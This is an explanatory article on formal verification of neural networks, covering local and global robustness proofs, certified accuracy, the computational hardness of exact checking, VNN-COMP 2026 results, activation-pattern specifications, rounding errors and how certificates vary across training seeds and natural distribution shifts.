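# Local worst-case proofs and typical behaviour in verified machine learning

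## What a proof about a neural network states, and why it is usually narrow

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves. Its methods come from the checking of software and computer chips, where an engineer writes down what a design must do and an algorithm either proves that the design does it or finds a case where it does not. Most proofs about neural networks so far cover a small region of inputs around a single example, such as a photograph and every near-copy of it. People who deploy a network usually want to know how it will behave across all the situations where it is used, and how often it will fail.

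### Networks, specifications and verifiers

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Verification research mostly studies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged (the unit is then "active") and replaces negative ones with zero (the unit is then "inactive"). A training algorithm, not an engineer, sets the weights by fitting them to examples, so reading them explains little. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, compares two tiny networks, each with two inputs and three ReLUs. One has only the weights 0, 1 and −1 and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and returns 3.049 for the pair (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It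 seems to approximate the maximum, but no number of such trials can prove that it stays close for every pair.

An image classifier takes pixel values, gives each class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) recounts how researchers proposed many defences against such examples, and how attackers who adapted to a defence often broke it. That history is a large part of the case for proofs, since a proof also rules out attacks that nobody has tried.

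A proof needs a specification, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the network must do. It usually has the form "for every input that meets this condition, the output meets that one". A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and either proves the specification, finds a counterexample, or stops without a verdict. A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a specification that the network violates, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example task that consists of one classifier for MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), one input image, one size of perturbation and a time limit. A correct verdict, whether a proof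 or a counterexample, earns 10 points, no verdict earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

Nearly all such proofs concern an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds them. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property may count as valid or invalid depending on how the machine carries out the arithmetic. Reasoning about the rounded arithmetic itself is possible but computationally hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), an overview, cites a proof that this problem is PSPACE-complete for specifications written over bits, which puts it in a class that most computer scientists believe to be harder than the one discussed below.

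### Local, global and typical-case statements

Write $f(x)$ for the scores that a network gives to an input $x$, and $F(x)$ for the class with the highest score. Local robustness at $x$, with radius $\varepsilon$, is the statement

$$\forall x' : \quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x).$$

A network is locally robust at a given input if every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of it gets the same prediction. For images, the distance may be the largest change to any single pixel, or the Euclidean distance between the two lists of pixel values. This property does not depend on the correct label, so a network that labels every picture a cat is locally robust at every input.

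Some inputs can be changed more than others before a network's output changes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used their verifier, Reluplex, to test five arbitrary inputs to a network from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For one input, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.025 in each input value alters the network's advice, and it found a change within 0.05 that does. For another, it proved that the advice held for changes of up to 0.1, the largest they tried.

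Global robustness makes a claim about all pairs of nearby inputs at once:

$$\forall x, x' : \quad \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x) - f(x')\| \le \delta.$$

The global statement limits how much the scores can change between nearby inputs, because the corresponding claim about predicted classes is false for any classifier of interest. Somewhere the prediction switches from one class to another, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together. (A classifier that may abstain near the boundary avoids this problem.) To check the global statement, Katz and colleagues placed two copies of the network side by side and used the verifier to search for two nearby inputs with distant outputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and they succeeded only on small networks.

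A typical-case guarantee tolerates failures and limits their frequency. With $D$ for the probability distribution from which inputs come, it reads

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\, f(x) \text{ violates the specification} \,\big] \le p.$$

The best-known guarantee is both local and worst-case, but the two terms describe separate properties. A statement is local or global depending on which inputs it is about, and worst-case or typical-case depending on whether it covers all of those inputs, however improbable, or an average over them. A statement can be local and typical-case. For example, Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, mentions the question of how likely a network is to change its classification when someone alters an input a little. Worst-case statements can also cover regions far larger than a ball around one example. Katz and colleagues proved for 42 of the ACAS Xu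 networks that they never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead.

The proof of that last result concerns a single piece of advice from a network, not the behaviour of the system around it. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long run of advice, on how the aircraft turn and on what the other pilot does. A claim about all of that together is called closed-loop. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. Closed-loop requirements also need a richer language than the formulas above, because they mention time. Bollig gives the example of a requirement that whenever some quantity reaches a critical threshold, it must soon fall back below that threshold.

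### Certified accuracy

Papers on robust image classifiers seldom report a single proof. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate, meaning a proof of local robustness at the chosen radius. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, that is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, F(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ and } F \text{ has a certificate of radius } \varepsilon \text{ at } x_i \,\big].$$

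Leino and colleagues reached a verified-robust accuracy (their term) of 63% on MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker staying within that radius could turn about two and a half pixels from black to white, or shift all 784 pixels by a little under 0.06 each.

The 63% figure combines a worst-case guarantee with an average. The guarantee holds everywhere inside each ball, but the average is taken over a sample of images and carries over to new images only so far as they come from the same source as the test set. With MNIST's 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about half a percentage point, assuming independent draws from an unchanged distribution. The other 37% of images include plain mistakes, correct predictions that a small change can overturn, and correct predictions that are stable but that the method could not prove stable, so an attacker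 cannot necessarily fool the network on all of them.

Inputs have no labels when the network is in use, so the first half of the condition, that the prediction is correct, cannot be checked. A user who receives a prediction with a certificate knows that no small change to the input would change it. To judge whether the prediction is likely to be correct, the user has to rely on ordinary accuracy statistics.

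### Labels in place of a specification

Proofs stay narrow because nobody can write down the correct answer for most inputs, the computation needed for exact checking becomes very large as regions grow, and the distribution of inputs in use is unknown.

A full specification of an animal classifier would have to state, in terms of pixel values, which pictures show a cat. Bollig observes that anyone who could write this down would probably not need a neural network. Labelled examples take the place of such a specification. Each label gives the right answer at one point of the input space, and the assumption that a tiny change never turns a cat into something else extends that answer to a small ball around the point. Local robustness is roughly the strongest requirement that the labels and this assumption supply.

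The balls also cannot be very large. Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier is locally robust with radius $\varepsilon$ at two points to which it gives different classes, then the points lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie in both balls, and the classifier would have to give it both classes. A classifier can therefore be correct and robust on a whole dataset only if the radius is less than half the distance between the closest two pictures with different labels.

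People can state broader properties when the inputs have a plain physical meaning. Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. An engineer can say that if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network should advise a strong right turn. That rule covers infinitely many situations and doesn't depend on particular examples. The networks were also meant to replace an existing lookup table, so they could be compared with it. Hardly any such rules or reference tables exist for photographs or text.

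### The cost of exact checking

Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks, which means deciding whether some permitted input produces a forbidden output, is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows an algorithm for any of them whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

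Their proof encodes 3-SAT puzzles as networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses over true-or-false variables, and each clause holds when at least one of its three terms is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ equals 1 when at least one of the terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$ is 1, and 0 when all three are 0. A negated variable is written as $1 - x$. The values of $n$ clauses add up to $n$ exactly when every clause holds. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any input makes the output $n$ could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The inputs may be any numbers between 0 and 1, so further ReLUs force them to stay near 0 or 1.

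Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, accepted this proof's conclusion but found gaps in the argument. The method for forcing inputs towards 0 and 1 did not work as stated. The argument that the problem is in NP relied on guessing an input and running the network on it, without showing that the guessed numbers have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active. For a given pattern of active ReLUs, the network is linear, so linear programming, a standard method, can find a violating input or show that none exists for that pattern. They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

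Proving that no violation exists is the complement of finding one, and its complexity class is called coNP. Wurm shows that local robustness of ReLU networks is in coNP when distance is measured as the largest change to any input or as the sum of the changes. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), deciding in general whether a property holds for every permitted input is coNP-complete even for networks four units wide, and approximating the worst-case output is also hard.

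These theorems are about the worst network that anyone could construct, and a trained network might be much easier to verify. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ to every weight and bias. He proves that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed this way, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP, which few researchers believe. If no such algorithms exist, the hard cases do not all depend on finely tuned weights that this noise would spoil. He also says that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and measurements are a better guide to how hard those are.

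In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on ACAS Xu networks, each of which has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to $2^{300}$ patterns of active and inactive units. The verifier had to consider only a tiny part of these patterns, because splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled the states of all the others. Yet checking one property over a large input domain took about 395,000 seconds, more than four days, for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on four more. Small regions are faster to check because most ReLUs cannot change state within them, so few patterns remain. At one input, proving local robustness took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for a radius of 0.1, about 2,400 times as long. Verifiers have since become much faster, but this reason for preferring small regions remains.

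### Interval bounds and splitting

Many verifiers avoid the full search by computing an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce on a region and usually some that it cannot. If every output in the set is safe, the network is safe on that region. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, starts from a lower and an upper bound on each input and computes bounds for each unit, layer by layer. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

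A one-line example shows what goes wrong. Take

$$f(x) = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

which equals 1 for every $x$, and try to prove that $f$ is positive on $[-r, r]$. Each ReLU has values in $[0, r]$. Interval arithmetic subtracts the largest possible value of one from the smallest possible value of the other, as if the two could vary separately, and so puts the difference in $[-r, r]$ and $f$ in $[1 - r,\, 1 + r]$. The lower bound is positive only when $r$ is below 1. For any larger region the method cannot prove a property that is true everywhere, and true by a wide margin.

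The error comes from treating repeated occurrences of one variable as independent. *LipBaB* (2021), which describes a program for measuring how steeply a network's output can change, notes that these errors accumulate from layer to layer. In a real network, every unit in the second layer depends on the same inputs, so the problem in the example occurs throughout the network.

Splitting the region into smaller pieces tightens the bound. Let $r = 3$. On $[-3, 0]$ both ReLUs are zero and interval arithmetic returns 1. On a piece $[a, b]$ to the right of zero it returns a lower bound of $1 - (b - a)$, which is positive if the piece is shorter than 1. Splitting $[0, 3]$ into four equal pieces gives a lower bound of 0.25 on each, so five pieces in all complete the proof. A method that carries formulas forward instead of numbers needs only two pieces, because $x - x$ cancels to the right of zero.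 The general procedure, called branch and bound, computes bounds, splits any pieces that remain undecided, and computes again. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines branch and bound with bounds that are linear functions of the input.

Cutting each side of a $d$-dimensional box into $k$ parts makes $k^d$ smaller boxes, so the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, ten parts per side make 100,000 boxes, which a computer can work through. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, just halving each side makes $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) states that splitting inputs becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs rises. A verifier can instead split on the states of ReLUs. The number of cases then doesn't depend directly on the number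 of pixels, but $m$ undecided ReLUs can still require up to $2^m$ cases.

### The unknown distribution

A worst-case proof does bear on typical behaviour, by a simple route. Suppose a verifier has proved the specification for every input in a region $R$. Failures can then occur only outside $R$, and

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{failure}] \;\le\; \Pr_{x \sim D}[x \notin R].$$

The proof limits the failure rate to the extent that inputs in use fall inside the verified region. Working out that extent requires knowing the input distribution $D$, which the verifier did not need for the proof.

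For images, balls around old examples contribute almost nothing to the right-hand side. A ball that allows each of 784 pixels to move by 0.1 fills at most $0.2^{784}$ of the space of possible pictures, about $10^{-548}$. Volume exaggerates the problem, since nearly all of that space is static that no camera will record. But a new photograph is still very unlikely to be a near-copy of an old one, so a certificate has to be computed for each new input. Leino and colleagues designed their classifier so that this takes very little computation. The share of inputs that will receive a certificate again depends on $D$.

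A verifier can in principle work on the typical-case statement itself if it has a formula for $D$, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) applies the splitting procedure to questions of this kind. In practice, the formula is missing. Engineers call the distribution of situations that a system meets in use its operational profile, and nobody has a formula for the operational profile of a camera on a public road. Developers instead use test sets and simulators, which supply samples from a distribution that somebody chose. Earlier work on certifying the aircraft system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues object that such trials cannot rule out a fault in a network whose inputs vary continuously. The trials do estimate how often the system fails, if real encounters resemble the simulated ones.

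## Image classifiers: how much of the data local proofs reach

The value of local proofs about image classifiers depends on how many balls around images a verifier can prove or disprove the property for, and how many new images fall inside the verified regions.

### Results of the 2026 competition

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 tools on 3,373 verification tasks. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it also won the year before. Vibecheck, which two developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in 2026. It settled 3,108 tasks and gave no wrong answers.

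The winner's results on six image benchmarks were as follows.

| Benchmark | Networks | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 17 or 19 convolutional layers | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 17 convolutional layers | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 2 or 3 layers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
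| Traffic signs | weights mostly limited to ±1 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Certified training | 7-layer networks trained for robustness | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

These numbers are not shares of ordinary images. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the first three benchmarks and removed images that a simple bound computation could already verify, which makes the networks look harder to verify than they are. For the transformers, the team also removed images on which a strong attack had found an adversarial example, which makes the networks look more robust than they are. On CIFAR-100 it kept some attackable images, about 18% of the total, to catch tools that claim false proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, found 33 counterexamples on CIFAR-100, as many as the winner, but did not prove robustness for any image.

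A proof about a large network can cover only a small region of inputs. The VGG-16 specifications allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. When only one pixel can change, the proof covers a tiny fraction of the input space.

A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them with attention, which language models also use. Attention is hard to bound, so the benchmark's designers used fewer layers and attention heads. The resulting networks classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered test images correctly. The allowed perturbation is 1/255 per value, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Even so, the winner could not decide 77 of the 200 instances within 100 seconds each.

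The tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 transformer instances, though it came tenth overall and settled only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances. It may be unusually good at transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image for which an attack could find a counterexample. They warn that this version may not expose unsound verifiers.

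Runs over complete test sets give a fairer measure of how much of the data proofs reach. The certified-training benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, the standard-width network had an accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. At 8/255, the same design reached only 57.19% and 35.49%, respectively.

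A wider network at 2/255 had a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.37%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%. The verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images, against 6.58% for the standard network. The wide network's timeouts took more than 16 days of computing in total. If every timed-out image were a success, the share of correct and robust predictions would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one, so these runs don't show which network is more robust.

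### Verifying many images together

Most verifiers analyse each image from scratch, even when the images are similar. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes BaVerLy, a sound and complete verifier that shares part of the analysis across images. It analyses the ball around each image separately through the early layers, then merges a small batch of balls at an intermediate layer and analyses them jointly from there. If the joint proof succeeds, every ball in the batch is robust. If it fails, BaVerLy removes the ball that seems to have caused the failure, checks it alone and continues with the rest.

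Merging at the input would work badly, because an over-approximation that encloses two different images also encloses many inputs that resemble neither. Images of one class tend to become more alike in deeper layers, so BaVerLy groups images whose ReLUs have similar active and inactive states. It learns what batch size to try during the run. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast, taking 6 hours instead of 24.

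The speed-up makes certified accuracy faster to measure, but the proofs still cover only the balls around the chosen images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that robustness in the tested balls does not guarantee robustness in unseen ones.

### How many new images the balls contain

Balls of radius 0.1 around all 60,000 MNIST training images together fill at most $10^{-543}$ of the space of possible pictures. Proofs that cover so little of the space can still be useful, because nearly all of it looks like static. By contrast, a proof about every picture whose top-left pixel is brighter than 0.5 would cover half the space but be worthless in practice, because that pixel is black in every MNIST image.

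A better measure is the share of test images that fall inside the verified regions. It estimates the probability that a new input from the same source will fall there too, and that probability limits the failure rate. For balls around training images, the share is zero. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reached that figure by measuring distances. Any two MNIST images of the same digit differed by well over 0.05 in at least one pixel, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 competition. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) again found no test image inside the balls at a radius of 0.2, although going from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the volume of a ball by up to $10^{236}$.

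The distance used here depends only on the pixel that differs most between two images. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, so two nearly identical digits can be almost as far apart as any two images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that even the closest pair of MNIST test images was 0.33 apart.

Faster verifiers would not fix this. In one example from the 2022 work, a handwritten 1 from the test set lies well away from its nearest training image, but the network classifies an adversarial example only 0.2 from that training image as an 8. Any ball around the training image large enough to reach the test image also contains this adversarial example, so no valid proof can cover it.

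The zero applies to proofs prepared in advance. If a system could instead wait up to 1,000 seconds to run the verifier on each new image, the standard CIFAR-10 network above would classify about two thirds of the images correctly with a certificate.

### Activation patterns as specifications

In 2022, Geng and colleagues proposed describing a class by the network's internal activations instead of by distance between images. Two images of the digit 1 may differ widely in their pixels and still leave most ReLUs in the same state, active or inactive. A neural activation pattern consists of a set $A$ of units that must be active and a set $D$ of units that must be inactive, and leaves all other units free. An input follows the pattern if it meets all these conditions.

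To find a pattern for the digit $\ell$, their algorithm runs all $n_\ell$ training images of that digit through the network and counts the number of images, $c_k$, that activate each unit $k$. It then sets

$$A_\ell = \{k : c_k / n_\ell \ge \delta\}, \qquad D_\ell = \{k : c_k / n_\ell \le 1 - \delta\}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, the pattern includes a unit only if every training image of the digit puts it in the same state. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.99 allows up to 1% of those images to put the unit in a different state, so more units qualify and fewer inputs match the whole pattern. The exceptions add up over hundreds of units, and in the 2024 experiments only about 75 to 80% of the training images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 followed their own digit's pattern at $\delta = 0.99$.

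The specification is that every input following the pattern for $\ell$ receives the label $\ell$, however far the input is from any known image. A standard verifier can check this, and the pattern makes the check easier because the verifier doesn't have to split on units whose state the pattern fixes. For the digit 1, the pattern in the 2024 experiments fixed 745 of the network's 1,024 ReLUs.

The 2022 paper reports how many of the 10,000 test images follow each digit's pattern. Its counts for the ten digits add up to the following totals.

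| $\delta$ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The loosest patterns cover nearly all the images but are too broad to verify. At $\delta = 1$, for any two digits, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns. Even when they limited the inputs to within 0.2 of a chosen image of a 1, the verifier could rule out only two of the nine possible wrong answers for that digit's pattern. At $\delta = 0.99$, they proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once, and that every input following the pattern for 1 is classified as a 1. That pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Their abstract presents the 84% as a figure for all of MNIST, but it applies only to this digit.

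The 2024 paper covers more images by removing conditions that the proof does not need. Its most thorough method frees one unit at a time and calls the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the unit stays free. For the digit 1, this took 745 calls, cut the pattern from 745 units to 491, and raised coverage of test images from 70.11% to 98.59%. Results for 0 and 4 were similar. A faster version frees random groups of units and reached 93.68% coverage for the digit 1 with 27 calls. The starting coverage of 70% does not match the 84% reported in 2022, although both papers describe the same network design and $\delta$.

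These results are for small networks. The 2024 paper also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, but no available verifier could check them. The estimated patterns rejected every adversarial image that Geng and colleagues generated with two standard attacks. Those attacks are designed only to cause a wrong classification, whereas an attacker who knew about the patterns would also try to satisfy them. The history of broken defences suggests that testing against such an attacker matters.

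### What a proof about a pattern establishes

The proof in the 2024 paper shows that the network assigns the corresponding class to every input that follows a verified pattern, which is a condition on the network's own units. It does not show that those inputs are, for example, pictures of a 1, so it does not support the paper's claim that data covered by such a pattern "provably belongs to the corresponding class".

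Suppose a developer accidentally swapped the labels 1 and 7 throughout the training data. The network would learn to call sevens "1". The algorithm would find the units that sevens activate, and the verifier could prove that every input with this activation pattern is classified as a 1. The proof would be valid, but the classification would be wrong for almost every image it covers. Balls around labelled images are less exposed to this problem because each one relies on a person's judgement about a particular image and the assumption that its near-copies share its label, whereas activation patterns use the labels only to decide which images to count.

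At its limit, the method would use "the score for 1 is the highest" as the pattern. This pattern covers every image the network calls a 1, but its proof is trivial and it adds no information beyond the network's answer. Removing unnecessary conditions moves a pattern toward this limit, because it enlarges the region for as long as the network's answer stays the same. Coverage of 98% therefore partly reflects how often the network classifies ones correctly.

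The wrongly matched images in the table show the same thing. If the verifier has proved the pattern for a digit, then the network's prediction provably differs from the label on any image that follows the pattern but has another label. Geng and colleagues argue that some of these images are ambiguous to people too, or badly labelled. That may well be so, but the proof cannot settle it; someone has to look at the images.

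Patterns are more useful for deciding when to refuse to answer. At $\delta = 0.99$, 7,815 of the 7,839 matches in the table (99.7%) are with the right digit. This is evidence that a match tends to accompany a correct prediction for new images from the same source. The evidence comes from counting labelled test images and does not depend on any proof.

The 2022 paper reports a verifier run on seven MNIST images on which the network was known not to be robust. The run covered only altered images that still follow the pattern. For six of the seven, the verifier proved that no such image within 0.3 changes the prediction. This protects against attackers only if the system refuses every image that breaks the pattern, since they are otherwise free to break it. With that rule, an attacker working within 0.3 of those six images can cause a refusal but not a wrong digit. According to the table, the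 system also refuses about 22% of genuine digits.

### Rounding and software errors

All of these proofs assume that the network's arithmetic is exact. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas subtracting first gives 1. A unit in a network may add up hundreds of terms, and different machines and software libraries add them in different orders, so one network can give slightly different scores on two computers. The differences are usually tiny, but when a proof leaves almost no margin between the two highest scores, rounding can reverse their order on an input that the proof covers.

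The verifier also rounds as it computes its bounds, which can make a bound slightly too tight and produce a false proof. PyRAT came third in 2026, and its developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor. In that claim, they do not mention the graphics processors that verifiers rely on for large networks.

The competition's organisers had to change how they judge counterexamples because of rounding. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the specification by less than a fixed tolerance. This in effect enlarged the region, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the original region, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and check the output. If the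 output misses the required condition by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot be used to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

Ordinary programming mistakes may be as serious. In the main track, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner. NeuralSAT still finished fourth. Two benchmarks exist largely to expose such errors. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers, and the other contains counterexamples that its designers planted where standard attacks rarely find them. In the longer term, the organisers want to require each tool to output its proofs, which would let a separate program check them. This would catch mistakes in the verifier, but it would account for rounding in the deployed network only if the proof also modelled that network's arithmetic.

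## Image classifiers: whether certificates hold up on new data and natural changes

A certified accuracy figure describes one trained network on one set of test images. It may change if a developer retrains the network or if the images come from a different source. Images in use also have no labels, and a certificate does not establish whether the prediction is right.

### Ten networks that differ only in random seed

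A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples, so the same code and data produce a different network for each seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks of one design on MNIST and stopped each as soon as its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per image to try to prove local robustness on the first 100 test images. They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, stopping training at 84% accuracy.

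On MNIST, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points across the ten networks. At a radius of 0.007, the share of images with a certificate averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a largest gap between two networks of 83 points. On Mars frost, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for the certified share. Le and Cao also split the 100 images into two halves and correlated each network's number of certificates on one half with its number on the other.

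| Dataset | Radius | Mean share certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.455 |
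| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 |

The experiment's design exaggerates how much more the certified share varies between networks than accuracy does. Training stopped at the same accuracy for every network, which keeps the accuracies close together. The certified share also falls steeply around the radii tested. On MNIST, the average share drops by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the radius, so a spread of 29 points between networks means their tolerances differ by roughly 0.001, or a seventh of the radius.

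The correlations on MNIST were high, meaning that networks that earned many certificates on one half of the images also tended to earn many on the other. Someone deploying one particular network can therefore measure its certified share on some images and expect a similar share on others from the same source. On Mars frost the correlation fell as low as 0.311, and Le and Cao conclude that a network that did well because of a lucky seed may not do as well on new data. Ten networks and 50 images per half are too few to settle this. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. A share of 60% measured on 50 images has a sampling error of about 7 points, as large as most of the differences between the Mars networks.

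Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points, none of them with a confidence interval. They argue that such gains are unconvincing when changing the seed alone can shift the result by more. But they used ordinary training for their own networks, and several of the surveyed papers are about certified training, which adjusts the weights so that a verifier's bounds become tight. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained MNIST networks with six such methods and reached certified accuracies between 98.21% and 98.52% at a radius of 0.1, more than ten times the largest radius in Le and Cao's experiment. Six results this close together would be very unlikely if seeds shifted them by 20 points. The extreme variance may therefore occur mainly with ordinary training. Le and Cao also tested only one architecture.

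Small gains are also suspect because they can come from uneven tuning. In published results at a radius of 0.3, the best method was 0.52 points ahead of the simplest one, which trains on interval bounds. When Mao and colleagues tuned all the methods equally well, the lead shrank to 0.15 points.

Some of the variation between seeds may also come from how easily a verifier can analyse each network. Le and Cao count only proofs, but a network can resist attacks on many images for which the verifier times out. Mao and colleagues trained one MNIST network against simulated attacks. It withstood a strong attack at radius 0.1 on 98.97% of test images, but their verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

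With certified training, whether an image is certified seems to depend mostly on the image rather than the network. All six networks trained for radius 0.1 certified the same 9,743 of the 10,000 test images, and all six failed to certify another 93. If the networks had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 9,062 and 0.

### Fog, new photographs and drawings

Most natural changes to an image fall outside certified balls. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that blur, fog or a small rotation can move an image a long way in pixel distance without changing its true label. Researchers have tested whether training a network to withstand small perturbations still helps it cope with natural changes.

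*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest early test, which covered 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, under 213 conditions. The paper distinguishes synthetic shifts, made by editing existing images, from natural shifts, which consist of unedited photographs from another source. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected to reproduce the original.

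Classifiers with higher accuracy on the original test set also do better on the new one, so a raw comparison would credit robustness training with gains that come from accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ to ordinary classifiers, which predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the old. They define the effective robustness of a classifier $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big).$$

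Among the classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs, correlated at 0.24 with robustness to synthetic corruptions and at −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to attacks was therefore almost no help in predicting effective robustness on the new photographs.

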